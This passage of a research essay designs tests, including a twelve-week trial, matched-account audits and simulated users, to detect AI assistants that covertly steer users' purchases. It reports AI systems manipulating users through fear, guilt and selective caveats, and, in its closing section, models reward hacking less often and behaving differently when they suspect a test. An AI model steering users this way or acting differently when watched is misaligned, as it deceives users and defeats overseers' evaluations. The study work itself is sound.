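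Appeals to fear and guilt may put people off, or the model may have used them because people were already resisting. The team didn't randomise individual tactics, so its data can't separate these explanations. Errors by the model that counted the tactics would also make any real relationship look weaker.

A simpler explanation is that ordinary one-sided argument produced most of the effect in both groups. Under non-explicit steering, 91% of replies contained none of the eight tactics, but the model was still arguing for one side. The list also leaves out selective use of facts. In the e-book experiment, the chatbot gave caveats mainly about the books it wasn't promoting, which none of the eight categories clearly covers. An assistant could therefore score zero on this measure of propensity and still steer people effectively.

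Instructions to manipulate did sometimes matter. In health, explicit steering was reliably better than non-explicit steering at changing and strengthening people's preferences, and in finance it was better at strengthening them. Nobody counted the tactics used in those domains, so we don't know whether the tactics caused the difference.

The evaluation provides little evidence about whether participants noticed the steering. They rated whether the chatbot had been "balanced and objective", and in public policy the average was 3.5 out of 5 under explicit steering and 3.7 under non-explicit steering. The chatbot gave many more manipulative replies under explicit steering, but participants rated it only slightly less balanced. No group used a neutral chatbot, so the false-alarm rate and sensitivity (d′) can't be calculated.

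### What one session leaves out

A single session can't show whether months of good advice make people less watchful, whether they miss a change because it is slow, or whether small effects add up or wear off. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, warn against concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because nobody found an unacceptable reply in a sample. They imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each sympathetic answer is acceptable by itself, but together they could make it harder for the person to consider other explanations.

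Longer experiments are feasible. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, list controlled studies of chatbots lasting three to twelve weeks, on subjects such as loneliness and emotional dependence. They also note that participants drop out of such studies and may behave differently if they know that researchers are reading their conversations.

### A twelve-week trial

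Researchers could test slow manipulation with an everyday choice such as coffee. Each week, participants would choose one of five comparable coffees with an assistant's help and receive the one they chose. They would also use the assistant for other everyday tasks, so that shopping was only a small part of what they used it for.

| Group | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | Honest advice | Honest advice |
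| Gradual | Honest advice | Favours one brand, more strongly each week |
| Abrupt | Honest advice | Honest until the middle of week 8, then favours one brand at full strength |
| Disclosed | Honest advice | Same as gradual, with a notice that names the brand and says the assistant promotes it |

A computer would pick a coffee brand at random for each participant. It would tell the assistant the brand only for participants the assistant was meant to steer. Unsteered participants would then choose their assigned brand 20% of the time on average, however popular each brand was.

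In the gradual group, the steering would grow by an eighth of its full strength each week, which adds up to the equivalent of 4.5 weeks at full strength. The abrupt group would be steered at full strength for 4.5 weeks, so both groups would receive the same total and finish at the same strength. However, the abrupt group would have 7.5 weeks of honest advice before the steering began, and the gradual group only four. No starting date removes every such difference, which is a reason to vary the dates in a larger trial.

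At "an eighth of full strength", the assistant should slant every answer slightly. If it instead slanted one answer in eight at full strength, each of those answers would be as conspicuous as in the abrupt group. Written instructions may be too coarse to produce a slight slant, but researchers can instead use a steering vector, which adjusts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction by a chosen amount. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used one to vary how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. Each step up raised the chatbot's relationship-seeking score by 2.39 points, while equivalent written instructions raised the scores of two commercial models by 0.78 and 1.83 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, and a pilot study would have to show that it can also make an assistant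 favour a brand.

The disclosed group would provide a check on the question used to measure noticing. If people who had read the notice did not report that the assistant favoured a brand, the question would be a poor measure. Comparing their purchases with the gradual group's would also show whether knowing about the steering helps people resist it.

### Asking without giving the answer away

Every direct question about bias alerts participants, so the order of measurement matters.

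1. Throughout the trial, participants can leave comments, and each week they answer a general question such as "Is there anything you'd like to tell us about the assistant?" Raters who don't know which group a comment came from mark any suspicion of steering.
2. At the end of week 12, everyone rates how sure they are that the assistant did or did not favour a brand.
3. Everyone then names the brand it would have favoured, including those who saw no bias. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.
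4. Researchers measure resistance from the purchases they have already recorded, so no question can influence it.

Researchers should ask the unsteered group the same questions and count any suspicions in that group as false alarms. Questionnaires about trust in AI should also come at the end. Poonsiriwong and colleagues gave theirs after the task to avoid priming participants. To find out when people begin to notice, researchers could ask different participants the direct question in different weeks, asking each person only once.

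Resistance shows up only as a difference in purchases between groups of buyers. If people who noticed the steering bought differently from people who didn't, that doesn't show that noticing caused the difference, because those who noticed may have been more careful shoppers from the start.

Researchers could also collect several of the signals proposed for everyday monitoring, such as how often participants look at other sources. Because the researchers would know which assistants were steering, they could test whether those signals detect it.

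### How many participants

Suppose 15% of the unsteered group report bias and the researchers want to detect a rise to 25% in a steered group. They accept a 5% risk of a false positive and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The number needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.25 − 0.15)² ≈ 247

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no answers vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference. So about 250 people in each group need to finish the trial. Detecting a rise from 15% to only 20% would take about 900 per group.

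Dropout greatly increases the number of people a test must recruit. The month-long ChatGPT trial excluded more than half of the people who enrolled. At that rate, four groups of 250 would require about 2,000 recruits. Dropout could also bias the result, because someone who suspects the assistant may stop using it. Researchers should therefore ask everyone who leaves why they left, and check whether more people leave the steered groups.

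### Is it the slowness or the trust?

Comparing the gradual and abrupt groups tests whether slowness hides steering, but not whether trust does, because both groups begin with a month of honest advice. Testing trust requires two more groups, who first use the assistant in the middle of week 8. The assistant steers one group at full strength from the start and gives the other honest advice.

The invented results below show how to interpret the comparison. In each row, 10% of unsteered users wrongly report bias, whether they are new or established.

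| New users, abrupt | Established users, abrupt | Established users, gradual | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 20% | Slowness hides the steering |
| 40% | 20% | 20% | Trust, or something else about longer use, hides it |
| 40% | 25% | 12% | Both contribute |
| 12% | 12% | 12% | This steering is hard to notice in any of these conditions |

With these false alarms, a noticing rate of 40% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0, and a rate of 20% to about 0.4. The table is informative only if the steering changed purchases by similar amounts in every group. If gradual steering barely changed what people bought, much as Kalla's covert chatbot barely changed political views, it would be unsurprising that few people noticed it.

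Established users trust the assistant more than new users do, but they also know what it normally recommends, which should help them spot a change. If both groups notice the steering equally often, trust and familiarity may have cancelled each other out. Researchers could vary trust separately from familiarity by having the assistant make a few harmless, obvious mistakes with half of the established users, such as getting a shop's opening hours wrong. If those users trusted it less and later noticed the steering more often than the other half, that would suggest that trust makes steering harder to notice.

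This part of the trial needs many participants because it compares two differences. Distinguishing a 30-point gap between steered and unsteered new users from a 20-point gap among established users would take about 500 people in each of the four groups. The gradual and disclosed groups would add 250 people each, so if half of all recruits drop out, the full trial would need to enrol about 5,000 people.

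### When people adapt to the assistant

Participants may respond differently to the same steering after several weeks of it. Trials of decision aids usually ignore this. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour during the trial. It proposes measuring four effects, and researchers could adapt those measures to steering.

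- The global effect compares people whom the assistant has steered all along with people it has never steered.
- The immediate effect compares people in their first week of steering with people who have never had any.
- The habituation effect compares people steered all along with people in their first week of steering.
- The skilling effect compares people after the assistant has stopped steering them with people it never steered. Wang and Baiocchi use it to study whether decision aids leave people more or less skilled. Here it would measure what remains of the steering.

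The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Suppose that in week 12 the assistant's favoured brand gets 20% of purchases in the unsteered group and 40% among people steered all along, a global effect of 20 points. If the brand gets 50% of purchases among people in their first week of steering, the immediate effect is 30 points and the habituation effect is −10, so the steering weakens with exposure. If it gets only 25% in that group, the immediate effect is 5 points and the habituation effect is 15, so the steering strengthens. A trial with only a steered and an unsteered group would show 20 points in both cases.

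To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi recommend starting the treatment at different times for some participants, stopping it at different times for others, and including groups that receive it throughout or not at all. In a steering trial, varying the start date would also show whether steering works better after six weeks of honest advice than after two.

If the assistant slants a random selection of each person's answers, comparing these with their other answers can give biased estimates. Wang and Baiocchi show that this happens when a decision aid is switched on and off in this way and earlier exposure affects later decisions. Earlier advice probably does affect later coffee choices, because someone who bought a brand on slanted advice in March may choose it on honest advice in April.

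Their method assumes that the algorithm stays the same during the trial. Abrupt steering meets this assumption once it starts, but gradual steering does not. The effects measured in the gradual group would describe one schedule of increases, and a faster or slower schedule could give different results.

### Deceiving people for three months

Participants in such a trial would have to consent to some deception. Telling them that certain assistants secretly promote a brand would act as a warning, and Orchinik and Rand found that even a general warning roughly halved political persuasion. The consent form could instead say that the researchers will withhold part of the study's purpose until the end, and that participants can leave at any time and keep the pay they have earned. This would still make some people suspicious. The unsteered group would read the same form, so its false-alarm rate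 would reflect that suspicion, but all the groups might be warier than ordinary users.

A review board chaired by independent academics supervised DeepMind's studies. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory comprehension quiz. They had invented the charities, funds and supplements, and they stopped people from leaving the browser window to look up the charities. Nobody could do that for twelve weeks, so a long trial would need real products.

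A long trial is also harder to justify ethically than a short one because the researchers would build up people's trust in order to abuse it. By the second month, some participants may be telling the assistant about debts or illnesses. Smith and colleagues argue that studies of manipulation must avoid methods that cause lasting harm. In this trial, the assistant should steer only the choice among five similar coffees at the same price and be honest about everything else. An independent monitor should be able to stop the trial.

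Debriefing should be specific. Researchers could show participants their own conversations with the slanted passages marked, tell them which brand the assistant had favoured, and ask permission to keep their data. In an experiment by Costello and colleagues, a correction that rebutted the model's false claims one by one more than reversed the model's effect on conspiracy beliefs, which suggests that such detail helps. Researchers should check a month later whether participants have become unduly suspicious of honest assistants.

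To measure how much of the steering's effect remains after it stops, researchers would have to delay the debriefing, perhaps by two weeks. That would prolong the deception, and a review board might reasonably refuse the delay or allow it for only a few participants.

Using harmless choices limits what the trial can show, because people may watch for steering more carefully when choosing a mortgage than when choosing coffee. King writes that DeepMind is still exploring how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes conversations, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs.

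### Matched accounts

A cheaper test needs no human participants. An auditor sets up pairs of accounts with the same history, location and requests, and changes only which seller profits. Researchers study hiring in a similar way, by sending employers identical résumés under different names. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) discusses similar tests of AI recommendations, in which changing only a product's or company's name can reveal a model's preferences.

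Suppose an auditor creates 100 pairs of accounts. In each pair, seller A pays commission on one account's purchases and seller B pays on the other's. The assistant gives both accounts the same recommendation in 70 pairs, so those pairs show no effect of payment. In the other 30, the recommendations differ, and in 24 of these the assistant recommends to each account the seller that pays commission on that account's purchases. If payment made no difference, the recommendations would be equally likely to differ in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur in only about one in 700 audits.

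To test for slow steering, the auditor would run the accounts for months and check whether the two sets of recommendations diverge. Everything else has to stay the same, including what the assistant knows about the user. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) found that chatbots recommended different brands when given a different description of the buyer.

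The biggest weakness is that outside auditors usually can't control who profits. They would need the firm to cooperate or a regulator to compel it. Otherwise, they have to compare recommendations before and after a seller starts paying instead.

How auditors access the assistant also matters. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) notes that most earlier research on AI shopping advice used questions written by researchers and sent them through a programming interface. Ordinary users go through an app, which may add memory, advertising or further instructions.

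The wording of test questions can also hide steering. In *Just Ask for a Table*, sponsored recommendations almost disappeared when users asked for a comparison. An auditor who asked only for comparisons would have found little wrong with those models, so test questions should come from real users where possible.

Even a perfect audit of this kind measures only what the assistant recommends, not whether people follow the advice or notice the bias.

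### Simulated users over long histories

Auditors can also have a language model play the user. It could simulate 40 weeks of shopping in a few hours, so they could check whether an assistant's advice changes as its record of the user grows. They could also run the same history twice, with different sellers paying each time.

An assistant can behave differently with simulated users than with real people. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced people with simulated users who had different levels of knowledge and resistance, the share of Gemini's replies containing manipulative tactics rose from 30.3% to 64.5% under explicit steering and from 8.8% to 22.3% under non-explicit steering. The researchers think this was probably because simulated users converse differently from real ones. Explicit steering still produced a larger share of manipulative replies than non-explicit steering, which suggests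 that simulations are better for comparing versions of an assistant than for estimating how often it will manipulate real people.

Auditors should use simulated users only to produce realistic requests, then examine the assistant's answers, because simulated users' choices and suspicions are weak evidence of real people's. They could check how realistic the requests are by replaying some real requests from consenting users and comparing the results.

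### When the assistant suspects a test

All of these tests could give falsely reassuring results if a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. Catching a model doing this may also be getting harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), an article by the UK AI Security Institute on its pre-release tests of models, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

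A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave differently, and there is little evidence about how much the suspicion matters. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of the transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. cheema criticises the company for doing little to estimate how this changed the model's behaviour.

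A small experiment suggests that a model can behave very differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task telling the model that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The share of attempts in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. These results, which peralice calls very tentative, concern cheating on a task rather than advice to shoppers.

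Auditors could tell the assistant in half of their requests that it is being tested. If it favoured its partner's products less often in that half, their other results would probably understate the steering too, since the assistant might sometimes detect a test without being told. Finding no difference would be less informative, because the assistant might have detected the test in both halves. A better check is to compare its answers in the audit with its answers to similar requests from real users who have agreed to share their conversations.

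The problem is smaller in the twelve-week trial, where real people make real purchases and the researchers control the steering. A model might still weaken the steering if it detected it was in an experiment, so researchers should measure the slant in its answers every week. Otherwise, they could conclude that nobody noticed the steering when the assistant had actually stopped steering.
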